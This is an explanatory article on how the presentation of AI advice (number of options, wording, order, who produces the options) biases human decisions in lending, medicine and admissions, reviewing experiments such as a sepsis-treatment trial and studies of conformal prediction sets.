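# Hidden biases in human-AI decisions and how to find them

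## What a human-AI decision system is and what counts as bias in it

In a human-AI decision system, a computer model supplies a score, a recommendation or a set of options, and a person makes the decision. Banks use such systems for loan applications, hospitals for diagnosis and treatment, and universities for admissions. The person usually keeps the final say, on the assumption that they will catch the model's mistakes.

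Someone has to choose how to present the model's output to the person making the decision, including how many options to show, in what order, and in what words. These choices can change the decision even though they don't change the facts of the case.

The operator is the person who makes or approves the decision with the AI's help. The designer is whoever builds, configures or tests the system, including its screens and workflow. Several organisations may share the designer's role. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), addresses both providers and deployers of such systems, and either may decide what the operator sees.

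### From the file to the recorded outcome

A loan application passes through five steps.

| Step | At the loan desk | Who controls it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | Income, debts, repayment history | Applicant and bank | Operator, in whole or in part |
| AI output | An estimated chance of default | Designer, through the choice of model and training data | Often the designer alone |
| Display | A label, a score or a list of possible loans | Designer | Operator, in one version |
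| Judgement | The officer weighs the file and the advice | Operator | Operator |
| Recorded outcome | Approved, declined, or approved on other terms | Operator enters it; designer decides what else the system stores | Operator, designer, auditors |

The operator sees the model's output only through the display. An officer who reads "high risk" may not know that the model estimated the chance of default at 21%, or that the designer set the cutoff for that label at 20%.

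A change early in this chain may not affect the final decision. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) followed 19,545 applications through the admissions process at a selective US university. They built two models that used the same inputs but were trained on slightly different historical data. The models were about equally accurate overall but put more than 70% of applicants in different score bands on a scale from 1 to 10. For each application, the admissions officer saw the score from one model, chosen at random. On average, a more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's probability of admission, even where the models disagreed substantially.

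That was a large experiment on real decisions, so its null result deserves weight. The setting helps explain it. The university meant the score as a rough guide for directing attention, used no cut-off at any stage, and left the decision to officers who also read essays and recommendation letters that the model did not use. Loan officers who see little besides the score could behave differently. The experiment also varied only the value of the score, not how it was shown.

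### Four features of presentation

A presentation feature is anything about how the system gives help that does not change the facts of the case.

Option count is the number of alternatives or recommendations the operator sees. A doctor on a ward may see one suggested antibiotic or a ranked list of four. This difference has legal consequences in the United States, where some clinical software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. Under *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), software that lists treatment options, ranked or not, can qualify for the exemption, but software that issues one specific directive does not. The FDA still does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley,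 reports that under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software had to offer more than one recommendation to avoid those rules.

Generation agency, or option source for short, is whether the person or the AI produced the options. A loan officer can choose among three repayment plans they drafted or three that the AI drafted, and the two sets could be identical.

An order effect is a change in the decision caused only by the sequence of information or judgements. For example, two nurses end up with the same facts, but one reads the AI's risk score before examining the patient and the other reads it afterwards. A framing effect is a change in the decision caused only by wording, when the content is the same. For example, a loan officer might read either that nine in ten such borrowers repay or that one in ten default.

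These definitions are harder to apply cleanly to real systems. A list of four antibiotics usually gives a doctor more information than a single name, so the doctor may decide differently with the list because they know more. Whether that difference is a bias depends on what the doctor should have decided with each screen.

### The benchmark decision

Bias is a systematic departure from the benchmark decision, which is the one a rational agent would make with the information the operator had. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) call this the normative decision in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*. A commuter who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a high chance of rain has decided well, even if the day stays dry. The paper uses an example of this kind to separate the quality of a decision from its outcome.

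Computing the benchmark requires the possible states of the world, the available actions, a scoring rule that assigns a payoff to each combination of state and action, and enough information to work out how likely each state is. The rational agent starts with prior beliefs, updates them based on what the screen shows, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff.

Hullman and colleagues illustrate this with a traveller who must decide whether to book a flight that might run late. Booking scores 0.5 if the flight is on time and −1 if it is late. Not booking scores −0.5 if the flight is on time and 0.8 if it is late. If p is the probability of a delay, booking has an expected score of 0.5 − 1.5p and not booking has −0.5 + 1.3p, so booking is better when p is below about 0.36. A traveller who correctly puts the chance of delay at 30% should book, and has made no error even if the flight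 turns out to be late. The threshold depends on the payoffs, so a traveller who does not know them cannot work it out.

The paper's main argument is therefore that an experimenter may attribute poor performance to bias only if participants had the information a rational agent would need to find the best decision. Participants who had it can still fall short because they held wrong prior beliefs, misread the display, updated their beliefs badly, chose badly given those beliefs, or misunderstood the task. Without that information, participants had to guess what the researchers wanted, so the results mix their errors with their guesses.

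Hullman and colleagues then checked 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, published between 2018 and 2021. Their framework applied to 39, and researchers had drawn conclusions about flaws in human decisions from all 39. Seven of these experiments gave participants enough information in every condition, three did so in only some conditions, and 25 did so in none. The papers on the other four gave too little detail to tell. In only seven of the 39 did researchers judge participants by the same scoring rule they had used to reward them.

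Two of the paper's authors divided the coding between them and discussed the difficult cases, so a second team might group a few studies differently. The imbalance is too large for those changes to reverse it. The sample ends in 2021, so it doesn't cover later practice.

One objection is that people bring their own knowledge to the task. A frequent flyer has some idea how often flights run late, and a credit officer knows the local employers. Hullman and colleagues reply that a researcher who relies on such knowledge is also grading participants on whether their prior beliefs match the researcher's data. They recommend asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice, and then treating the task as a choice between the two answers.

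*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines the level of reliance as the probability that an operator follows the AI, right or wrong, when its answer differs from the operator's own first answer. The benchmark is the expected score of a rational agent who chooses between the two answers case by case. The baseline is the score from always using whichever source is better overall. An operator can fall short of the benchmark by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by following it the right number of times but in the wrong cases. More training in when to trust the AI might help operators choose the right cases without correcting how often they follow it. The method has a drawback for studies of presentation, because asking for a first answer changes the order of events.

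Hullman and colleagues accept that a well-randomised comparison can show that the AI's help changed decisions, even without a benchmark. But without one, it cannot show that either group decided badly.

If two screens present exactly the same information differently, a rational agent with a clear preference makes the same decision with both. So if operators randomly assigned to one screen decide differently from those assigned to the other, some of them must have departed from the rational benchmark, even if nobody can tell which screen caused this. The inference fails if one screen contains an extra fact, or if operators reasonably read its wording as a hint about what their employer wants. Lee and colleagues used a similar idea when they tested whether decisions changed with an arbitrary choice of model, which let them study a setting with no single correct answer.

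### Bias and random inconsistency

Operators also disagree with one another, and with their own earlier decisions, for no good reason. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist says that bias is the average of the errors and noise is their variability. The two count equally towards total error, since mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. At one insurance company, executives expected underwriters' judgements of the same case to vary by about 10%, but they varied by closer to 55%.

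The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* uses a fingerprint example to distinguish noise from bias. An analyst who sees only the print, and calls it a match on one occasion and inconclusive on another, is noisy. It is bias if the analyst changes the answer after hearing that ballistics evidence points to a different conclusion.

Bias and noise call for different remedies. In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) models reviewers whose bias is constant but whose noise varies independently from one judgement to the next. Averaging twelve independent judgements cuts the noise to 0.29 of one reviewer's. If the reviewers' biases are correlated at 0.9, perhaps because they all had the same training, averaging the twelve reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent reviewers would. The 1.1 figure is calculated from stated assumptions and has not been tested by experiment,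 but the same reasoning applies to screens. If a display pushes every loan officer towards approval, a second signature will not remove that bias when both signatories read the same display.

Kahneman also told Nesterak that people can recognise bias in a single decision, as when an employer turns down a woman because she is a woman, whereas noise appears only in statistics. Presentation effects push decisions in a consistent direction, as biases do, but like noise they can't be recognised in a single decision, such as one approved loan. Finding them requires comparing many decisions made with different wordings.

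### Main effects and interaction effects

Such comparisons become harder when several features vary. Suppose a bank sends equivalent files to its officers through four versions of one screen. The results in this table are invented.

| | "Nine in ten repay" | "One in ten default" |
|---|---|---|
| **One recommendation** | Officers approve most files | Officers approve about half |
| **Three options** | Officers approve about half | Officers approve about half |

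The main effect of a feature is its average effect over all settings of the other features. Averaged over both rows, the repayment wording raises approvals somewhat. An interaction effect is how much one feature's effect changes when another feature changes. Here the wording raises approvals a good deal when the officer sees one recommendation and not at all when the officer sees three options, so the average understates the effect in the first case and overstates it in the second.

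A bank that tested the wording only on its three-option screen would find no effect and might then use it on the other screen. Averages can mislead even more. If the repayment wording raised approvals in the top row and lowered them equally in the bottom row, its main effect would be zero even though every officer used a screen that shifted decisions.

### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring is the pull of a first value or opinion on later judgement. A loan officer who starts from the system's suggested limit of $12,000 may settle closer to that figure than an officer who first works out a limit alone. The first value can come from anywhere, including a colleague's guess.

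Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough checking. The FDA distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a clinician follows incorrect advice, such as prescribing the wrong drug on the system's suggestion. In an error of omission, a clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared, such as missing a dangerous drug combination when the software raised no alert. The agency adds that urgency makes automation bias worse. Cooley points out that the agency supports its concern with a single aerospace paper from 2004.

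The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with classifications suggested by an AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. Some of that fall may not be bias, because a rational reader will sometimes follow usually reliable advice when it is wrong. Comparing assisted readers with people who had no AI helps show how much harm the advice did. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studies debt cases that courts decide because the debtor never responded. It compares how many of the AI's incorrect recommendations assisted reviewers corrected with how many of the same cases unassisted reviewers got right. The differences were small, with a general trend towards over-reliance.

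Advice from an informative and accurate AI system can also make decisions worse, even when people don't give it extra weight because it comes from a machine. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a physician who has read a patient's test results and then receives an AI recommendation that already takes them into account. A physician who treats the recommendation as independent evidence counts the tests twice. In the paper's model, AI help makes decisions worse whenever the loss from such misuse exceeds the value of what the AI adds to the human's own knowledge.

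The labels overlap in practice. A risk score that appears before the doctor has formed a view may act as an anchor, carry extra weight because it comes from a machine, and repeat evidence the doctor already has. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) notes that AI agents can amplify both anchoring and automation bias, and that most earlier studies looked at single-step decisions or at one person with one AI agent.

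### Hidden from the operator, hidden from the designer

A loan officer who approves a loan after reading "nine in ten repay" cannot check what they would have done after reading "one in ten default", because they saw only one version. The admissions officers in Lee and colleagues' experiment likewise saw only one score for each application. The researchers could estimate the effect of showing the other score only because they used random assignment across thousands of files.

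The designer has access to every version but can still have difficulty measuring their effects. If a log stores the file, the model's score and the final decision, but not the wording or the order of items on the screen, the designer can't use it to compare one presentation with another. Overall accuracy may also stay the same while officers become more willing to approve loans, a shift that signal detection theory treats separately from the ability to tell good loans from bad. Hullman and colleagues found similar gaps in research on such decisions, with some of the papers they reviewed giving little detail about exactly what the experimenters had told participants.

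## How the number of options changes the decision

A longer list of options can change an operator's decision by giving them more information, but the number of options also affects the decision for reasons that have little to do with the facts of the case.

People choose an option more often when it appears on a list, even if it is a poor one, and choose options missing from the list less often. The length of the list also affects how much attention each entry gets. A physician with two minutes for a case has to divide them between the patient's file and the AI's suggestions, so a longer list leaves less time for the file. The effort of comparing options can also grow faster than the list, since three options make three pairs to compare and five make ten. A tired operator may stop at the first option that looks acceptable.

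The suggestions on a list can also conflict. If one is to give more fluid and another is to give a diuretic, which removes fluid, the operator may conclude that the AI is unsure. That conclusion may be correct, and it may prompt a closer look at the case, but it may also lead the operator to ignore useful advice.

### Choice overload

Psychologists studied long lists before AI systems produced them. In 2000 Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported that shoppers who stopped at a display of 24 jams were less likely to buy jam than shoppers who stopped at a display of six. Researchers came to call this choice overload. In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues pooled the experiments on it and found a mean effect near zero. But a 2015 meta-analysis by Alexander Chernev and colleagues found overload under certain conditions, such as when the options are hard to compare or people are unsure what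 they want.

This research mostly concerns shoppers choosing products such as jam, which is a matter of taste. A physician can choose the wrong treatment, and an AI system may suggest two or three treatments, far fewer than 24. The older findings are therefore a reason to test short lists of professional advice, but they don't predict the result.

### One treatment, several treatments, or treatments to avoid

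Doctors treat the low blood pressure caused by sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with intravenous fluids, drugs called vasopressors, or both. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first checked an AI system against the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations scored better overall than the original doctors' decisions, but that advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case, such as when patients had abnormal results in several organ systems. The researchers then built an experiment around six complex cases in which they expected the AI's advice to be imperfect.

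In the experiment, 228 US critical care physicians each decided on four to six written cases. For each case they chose from 14 to 16 treatments on a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other. Five specialists had already rated every treatment from 1 to 7 without seeing the AI's advice, and the researchers called a choice optimal if it had the highest rating for that case.

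The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three kinds of advice. "Recommended Treatment" showed the treatment with the lowest estimated risk of death. "Options to Consider" showed two or three treatments with low estimated risk, and "Options to Avoid" showed the one to three treatments with the highest risk. Every physician also decided one randomly chosen case without advice.

| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice | Choices of a treatment the AI named, without and with the advice |
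|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – | – |
| Recommended Treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% | 8.0% → 26.8% |
| Options to Consider | 47.9% | 31.2% | 15.6% → 38.5% |
| Options to Avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% | 10.2% → 4.6% |

The figures for always following the advice come from a simulation, in which the researchers sampled unaided physicians' choices that agreed with it.

Physicians who saw one recommended treatment had about twice the odds of making an optimal choice as those who saw treatments to avoid (odds ratio 2.08, p = 0.002). No other difference in the share of optimal choices was statistically significant. The gaps between one recommendation and several treatments to consider (p = 0.14) and between one recommendation and no advice (p = 0.077) could be due to chance. Physicians who saw treatments to consider or treatments to avoid did not differ significantly from unaided physicians.

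The researchers had planned to compare the full ratings from 1 to 7, and on that measure the same difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). In a further analysis that counted good-enough treatments as well as the best ones and adjusted for the quality of the advice, one recommendation did better than no advice and both of the alternatives. Since the result depends on the choice of analysis, it is weak evidence that one recommendation is better than none.

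#### How physicians did better than the advice

The experiment gives much clearer evidence that physicians chose a treatment more often when the AI listed it. A single recommendation raised the share who chose the named treatment by about 19 percentage points. Options to Consider, which named two or three treatments, raised the share who chose any of them by about 23 points. Both increases were significant, and neither differed significantly between good and poor advice. When the options to consider were poor, the share who chose one of them rose from 1.8% to 17.8%.

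Options to Avoid had the opposite effect, and did harm, when the AI warned against a good treatment. In those cases, the share choosing a named treatment fell significantly, from 15.5% to 4.1%. Across all cases, the drop in choices of the named treatments was not significant (p = 0.073).

The single recommendation was optimal in only about a third of decisions, so it should have made physicians' decisions worse if they had only accepted or ignored it. The researchers therefore also counted adjacent treatments, those one step away from a named treatment on the grid. For example, a physician might accept the AI's plan for fluids but add a vasopressor.

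When the single recommendation was poor, the share of adjacent choices rose from 25.5% to 38.8%, though this increase was not significant by itself (p = 0.09). When the recommendation was good, the share fell significantly, from 48.7% to 21.3%. The two shifts also differed significantly from each other, so physicians responded differently to good and poor recommendations. With Options to Consider, adjacent choices fell from 47.1% to 36.1% (p = 0.058), and this change did not differ significantly with the quality of the advice.

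Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that an unexpected recommendation made physicians reassess the patient and then adjust the AI's plan. Physicians' accounts give this some support. Those who saw one recommendation were more likely to say the AI had made them second-guess their plan. A few who saw several options complained that they were confused, and one wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence."

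Another explanation is that the poor recommendations happened to be next to good treatments on the grid. When the single recommendation was poor, adjacent choices were optimal far more often than choices further away. A physician who started from the AI's suggestion and moved one step, as people do with an anchor, could have reached the best treatment without reassessing the patient. Six cases are too few to rule this out. The researchers also added the analysis of adjacent treatments after collecting the data, to explain the main result.

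#### Why the experiment cannot isolate option count

The three kinds of advice differed in more than the number of treatments they named. Recommended Treatment named one treatment and supported it, while Options to Avoid named one to three and warned against them. The only significant difference in decision quality could therefore have come from the number of treatments, the wording, or the AI naming its worst options instead of its best.

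Comparing Recommended Treatment with Options to Consider comes closer to testing the effect of option count, because both pointed to treatments with low estimated risk. But their labels differed, and the longer list showed physicians treatments that the single recommendation left out. The difference in optimal choices between the two was also not significant. A cleaner test would show one, two or three treatments under identical wording, and would do the same for treatments to avoid.

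### One, three or five AI advisers

The number of options can also mean the number of separate opinions. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people advice from one, three or five AI advisers. In this part of the study, 260 crowdworkers in Japan each judged 50 cases in one of three tasks. They predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Participants answered on their own, read each adviser's prediction and explanation in turn, and then gave a final answer.

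Each adviser was a small prediction model that got exactly 35 of the 50 cases (70%) right, but the advisers often disagreed on particular cases.

People answered more accurately with three advisers than with one on two of the three tasks. Mean accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. The number of advisers had no significant effect on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task, although the dating result came close (p = 0.064). Each group had about 30 people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The lack of a significant improvement over one adviser also does not show that five are worse than three.

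A rational person should usually do better with more advisers, because the advisers' errors partly cancel out. If advisers who are each right 70% of the time made independent errors, a majority of three would be right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. The advisers in this study learned from the same pool of 500 cases, so their errors probably overlapped and the gain would have been smaller. People who did better with three advisers than with one may therefore have been using the extra information sensibly. The lack of further gain with five advisers is harder to explain, unless the advisers' errors overlapped heavily or people used the extra advice badly.

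#### Agreement and disagreement

The number of advisers had little consistent effect on how often people followed the majority, but agreement among the advisers had a large effect. In the income task with three advisers, participants who had started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time when all three advisers were wrong, compared with 60% when two were wrong and one was right. Unanimity also helped participants who had started with the wrong answer. They switched 90% of the time when all three advisers were right, compared with 46% when only two were.

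Tsuchiya and Baba found that when five advisers split four to one, people's final answers were more accurate than their first ones. When the advisers split three to two, accuracy did not improve significantly on any task, and confidence fell significantly on the income and reoffending tasks.

If the advisers are equally accurate and err independently, a three-to-two split is as informative as a two-to-one split, because one side leads by a single vote in both cases. But people improved after two-to-one splits and not after three-to-two splits. The comparison is rough, because the advisers' errors were probably related and different people saw the two panel sizes. Still, it fits the idea that a larger panel with a visible disagreement is harder to use, even when the balance of evidence is the same.

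The researchers also gave three-adviser panels names, photographs of faces and a conversational tone. Accuracy did not change significantly.

### Prediction sets

So far, the designer has fixed or nearly fixed the number of options before the case arrives. A prediction set instead varies in length with the case. The model lists as many answers as it needs to include the right one with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the error rate the designer chooses to accept. The usual method for building these sets is conformal prediction.

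Suppose a clinic wants a model to list possible diagnoses from photographs of skin, with an α of 0.2. The clinic takes nine past patients whose diagnoses it knows and whose data were not used to train the model. For each patient, it calculates a score by subtracting the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis from 1. A low score means the model did well. In order, the scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90.

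The clinic needs a cutoff that a new patient's correct diagnosis will meet at least 80% of the time. To find it, the clinic multiplies 1 − α by one more than the number of past patients and rounds up if necessary. Here that gives 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the cutoff is the eighth-lowest score, 0.70. The model then lists every diagnosis with a score of 0.70 or less, meaning every diagnosis it gives a probability of at least 0.30.

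| New patient | Eczema | Psoriasis | Melanoma | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | Eczema |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | Eczema, psoriasis |

The method works because the new patient's score is equally likely to fall in any of ten positions among the nine old scores, and in eight of those positions it is no higher than the cutoff. This assumes that the new patient resembles the past ones, so that the order in which the ten arrived carries no information about their scores. If the clinic starts to see a different kind of patient, the guarantee can fail.

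Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, warn that people can mistake this guarantee, which holds only on average, for a statement about the individual patient. If sets include the right diagnosis 90% of the time for the three-quarters of patients with common conditions, but only 50% of the time for the rest, the overall rate is still 80%. A doctor would be wrong to rely on the 80% figure for a patient with a rare condition.

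They also point out that a set does not show how likely each entry is, so it is unclear how a rational person should choose from it. Patient B's set leaves out melanoma, which the model gives a 25% probability. If that probability is accurate, a doctor might well order a test, because missing a melanoma is much worse than doing an unnecessary test. A doctor who sees only "eczema, psoriasis" lacks the information to weigh those risks, which accurate probabilities would provide.

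#### Whether sets of varying length help

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial with three tasks: naming objects photographed from odd angles, identifying the emotion in online comments, and classifying names in sentences. One group had no help, another always saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw prediction sets that varied in length. Participants could choose any answer, including one outside the set.

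The researchers matched sets that always had three answers with sets of varying length, so that both kinds would include the right answer about equally often. On the object task, for example, the fixed sets included it 95.0% of the time and the varying sets 94.1%. People who saw varying sets were significantly more accurate on all three tasks than those who saw fixed sets. People were not always faster with sets than with no help.

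Cresswell and colleagues conclude that people used the length of a set as a signal of uncertainty. But the varying sets were also shorter on average, with 1.68 answers on the object task, 2.49 on the emotion task and 1.82 on the name task, compared with three in the fixed lists. Participants may have done better simply because they had fewer wrong answers to rule out, whether or not they took a long set as a warning. A comparison with fixed lists of the same average length would help separate the two explanations, though shorter fixed lists would probably also include the right answer less often.

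### Whether people should be free to choose outside the set

A designer who narrows the options also has to decide whether the operator may choose an option outside the list. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested both approaches with 2,751 people who sorted distorted images into 16 categories, such as dog, truck and chair. In the strict version, participants had to choose from the narrowed list, called a prediction set. In the lenient version, they could also select "Other" and then choose any category. If the set was empty, both versions allowed any answer.

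Without help, people were right 76.0% of the time, and the model alone was right 84.8% of the time. People were consistently more accurate under the strict version than the lenient one across the α values that gave competitive results.

This result is not very surprising. If the set includes the right answer for 95 of every 100 images, the freedom to choose an answer outside it can help with at most five. For the other 95, any answer outside the set is wrong. The freedom therefore improves accuracy only if people can tell well enough which sets lack the right answer.

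The strict version also leaves participants no choice when the set has only one option, so part of its accuracy is really the model's accuracy. The participants had little information besides the image, but a loan officer who has met the applicant may know something that the model does not, which would make the freedom to choose an option outside the set more valuable.

In the same experiment, when the set contained the right answer, people found it more often in smaller sets, except on easy images, where they were nearly always right anyway. Some of this advantage would arise even from guessing, because a random choice from two answers is right more often than a random choice from six. The result still shows that adding wrong answers to a list can make people less likely to choose the right one.

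Higher average accuracy can also hide harm in particular cases. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) defines harm as a case that a person would have got right alone but gets wrong with the system. Under a strict rule, which limits people to the answers in the system's set, this happens whenever the set omits the correct answer that the person would have chosen. The researchers offer a method for keeping such harm below a chosen rate, and they found a trade-off between harm and accuracy in data from two studies with human participants. In a hospital, a strict rule would also defeat part of the purpose of having a doctor decide, because the doctor could not correct a set that omits the right diagnosis.

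#### Restricted choices in a wildfire game

A strict rule can also help when each decision affects the next. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game in which they fought a forest fire on a grid of 100 squares. On each turn, the player chose one burning square to put out. The system allowed only squares that an AI rated close to its best choice. The researchers varied how close the rating had to be, from a setting that allowed any burning square to one that left players almost no choice but the AI's top pick.

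Players did best with an intermediate level of restriction, which left them a few good moves to choose from. Their average reward was 29.65% higher than when they played without restrictions and 2.31% higher than when the AI played alone, so their choices improved on the AI's own.

The small lead over the AI was statistically significant, but it is likely to be partly luck because it was the best result among the 45 settings the researchers compared. The game was also simple, as they acknowledge. No group saw the AI's suggested squares while remaining free to choose others, so the experiment can't show whether the restriction helped or whether the suggestions alone would have been enough.

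### A model of how long the list should be

*Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) treats the length of a recommendation list as something to optimise. In the model, a shopper and an AI assistant share a goal. The shopper knows what they want but finds it tiring to explain. They send the assistant a description that can be more or less precise, the assistant recommends n products, and the shopper picks the best match.

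The shopper's payoff is the quality of the match minus two costs. The communication cost grows with the amount of information in the description. The search cost is proportional to the logarithm of the number of products, so doubling the list always adds the same amount, whether it goes from one product to two or from 10 to 20.

When explaining takes more effort, the best description is less precise and the best list is longer. If explaining takes enough effort, the shopper should say nothing and rely entirely on the list. When searching takes more effort, the best list is shorter and the shopper should explain more.

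These results assume that the assistant draws its recommendations at random from its beliefs about what the shopper wants. A more carefully designed assistant would choose products closer to the shopper's description, especially when the list is short. If it can recommend only one product, it should offer the one that matches the description. For such an assistant, and for products with many features, the best policy relies on either explanation or search, whichever takes less effort.

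The best list length can grow very quickly with the number of features that matter to the shopper. In the model it is roughly e^(αd), where d is the number of features and α is a growth rate that depends on the costs (this α is unrelated to the error rate of a prediction set). In an example with 15 features and a growth rate of 0.15, Dong and colleagues report a best length of 15 products. The formula gives about nine, so the example is best read as showing that a list of moderate length can be reasonable.

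For decisions like the ones in the sepsis experiment, the main limitation is the assumption that the shopper always recognises the best product on the list. Under this assumption, a longer list can take more effort, but it can never lead the shopper to choose a worse product than they would have chosen from part of it. However, the participants who sorted distorted images missed the right answer more often when it was in a larger set, except on the easy images.

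## What changes when the AI, not the person, produces the options

A physician treating a patient with low blood pressure can write down three possible treatments and choose one, or choose from three that an AI system has listed. When the AI lists the treatments instead of the physician, three things change at once.

When a model lists the treatment options instead of a physician, the content of the list usually changes, because the two rarely come up with the same three treatments. Because the physician didn't produce the list, they may also read the file less closely and give up the options more readily. The physician's belief that the list came from a machine can raise or lower their opinion of it before they read it.

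A hospital that finds a difference between the two situations needs to know what caused it, because a better model may fix poor content but won't help physicians who distrust any list with an AI label.

### Separating the three with a yoked design

A yoked design gives one person's output, unchanged, to someone else. *Support for learning under naturalistic conditions* describes a simple case in which one group of participants visited virtual museum exhibits and wrote down what they remembered, such as the use of porcupine quills to decorate moccasins. Each person in a second group visited the same exhibits, then reread and retyped the notes of a randomly matched person from the first group. Both people in each pair worked with the same sentences, but only the first had recalled them.

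A hospital could apply the same idea to lists of treatments by randomly assigning physicians to five groups.

| Group | Who wrote the list | What the physician believes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The physician | "I wrote this" |
| B | Another physician | "A colleague wrote this" |
| C | Another physician | "An AI wrote this" |
| D | The AI | "An AI wrote this" |
| E | The AI | "A colleague wrote this" |

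Physicians in groups B and C receive exact copies of group A's lists for the same patients, so B and C differ only in the label. D and E also differ only in the label. C and D have the same label but different content. The lists in A and B are identical, but only the physicians in A produced theirs. Comparing A directly with D mixes the effects of the label, the content, and whether physicians produced the list themselves.

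Comparing A with B is still flawed because physicians in A spend longer with the file while they write. Physicians in B should have the file for the same length of time before the list appears. Groups C and E also require false labels, so the experiment suits volunteers working on written cases better than staff treating real patients.

*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar design to separate the effect of the content from the effect of what people believe about its origin. Participants saw 240 faces, some real and some AI-generated, for four seconds each. Either kind could be labelled "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", or have no label. The unlabelled faces help show whether one label lowers people's opinions of the faces or the other raises them.

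#### What producing the options adds

Showing people a stranger's list can make the comparison unfair. *Do it yourself* (Brod, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who see a prediction they would never have made may get confused or frustrated, and may do worse for that reason alone.

Their experiment with 95 children aged five to seven reduced this problem. The children were learning what determines how much water an object displaces. About half predicted the result of each demonstration, while the others saw the predictions of a fictitious child. A statistical model had generated those predictions to fit the starting beliefs of the child who saw them. Children who made their own predictions scored 91% on a later test, compared with 81% for the others. On a test of applying the idea to new problems, they scored 75%, compared with 67%.

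The difference on the new problems was significant only on a one-sided test, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved from the pretest to the later test. The experiment is modest evidence that producing an answer helps people understand a problem, but it provides little evidence about how well a trained physician chooses between treatments.

Producing something can also make people less critical of it. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* discusses a 2015 experiment by Trouche and colleagues, in which participants wrote arguments about reasoning problems and then judged what they thought were other people's arguments. One of these was secretly their own. More than half of the people who did not notice the trick rejected their own argument. But about half of all participants noticed, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. Since these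 people had tended to do well on the problems, Discover suggests that some of the others may not have been paying attention.

A physician who writes the list might therefore understand the options better but examine them less critically, which could make the decision better or worse. Who writes the list may also matter after the decision, because people need motivation to put an idea into practice, and *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) cites research showing that working with language models often makes people feel less ownership of their ideas.

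#### What the label adds

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) cites several studies of emotional support which suggest that people find a reply less satisfying and less empathetic when it is labeled as AI-written. The label could have the opposite effect on an operator who trusts machines too much.

In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated online comments with different source labels. They rated comments with a human label significantly higher than unlabelled ones, but an AI label made no significant difference. This suggests that people gave extra credit for the human label rather than marking comments down for the AI label. Without the unlabelled group, the study would still have found a gap between the two labels, but readers might have concluded that people mark down AI writing. Familiarity with AI did not seem to protect people from the label's effect.

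### When the best option is missing

Labels and authorship affect how people choose from a list, but people can't choose an option that isn't on it. If they must choose from the list, their chance of choosing the best option is the chance that the list includes it multiplied by the chance that they choose it when it is listed.

Suppose physicians' own lists include the best treatment in 75% of cases, and physicians choose it in 90% of those. They then choose the best treatment in 0.75 × 0.90 = 67.5% of all cases. Suppose the AI's lists include it in 90% of cases, but physicians choose it in only 80% of those, which gives 0.90 × 0.80 = 72%. Physicians choose the best treatment more often overall with the AI's lists, even though they choose it less often when it is listed.

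The result reverses if the AI's lists include the best treatment only 80% of the time, since 80% × 80% = 64%. The table shows the three situations for 1,000 patients.

| | Physicians' own lists | AI's lists | Weaker AI's lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best treatment missing | 250 | 100 | 200 |
| Listed but not chosen | 75 | 180 | 160 |
| Chosen | 675 | 720 | 640 |

The AI's lists beat the physicians' own only if they include the best treatment more than about 84% of the time. These figures are invented, but a hospital could estimate the real ones by asking experts to identify the best treatment for a set of test cases.

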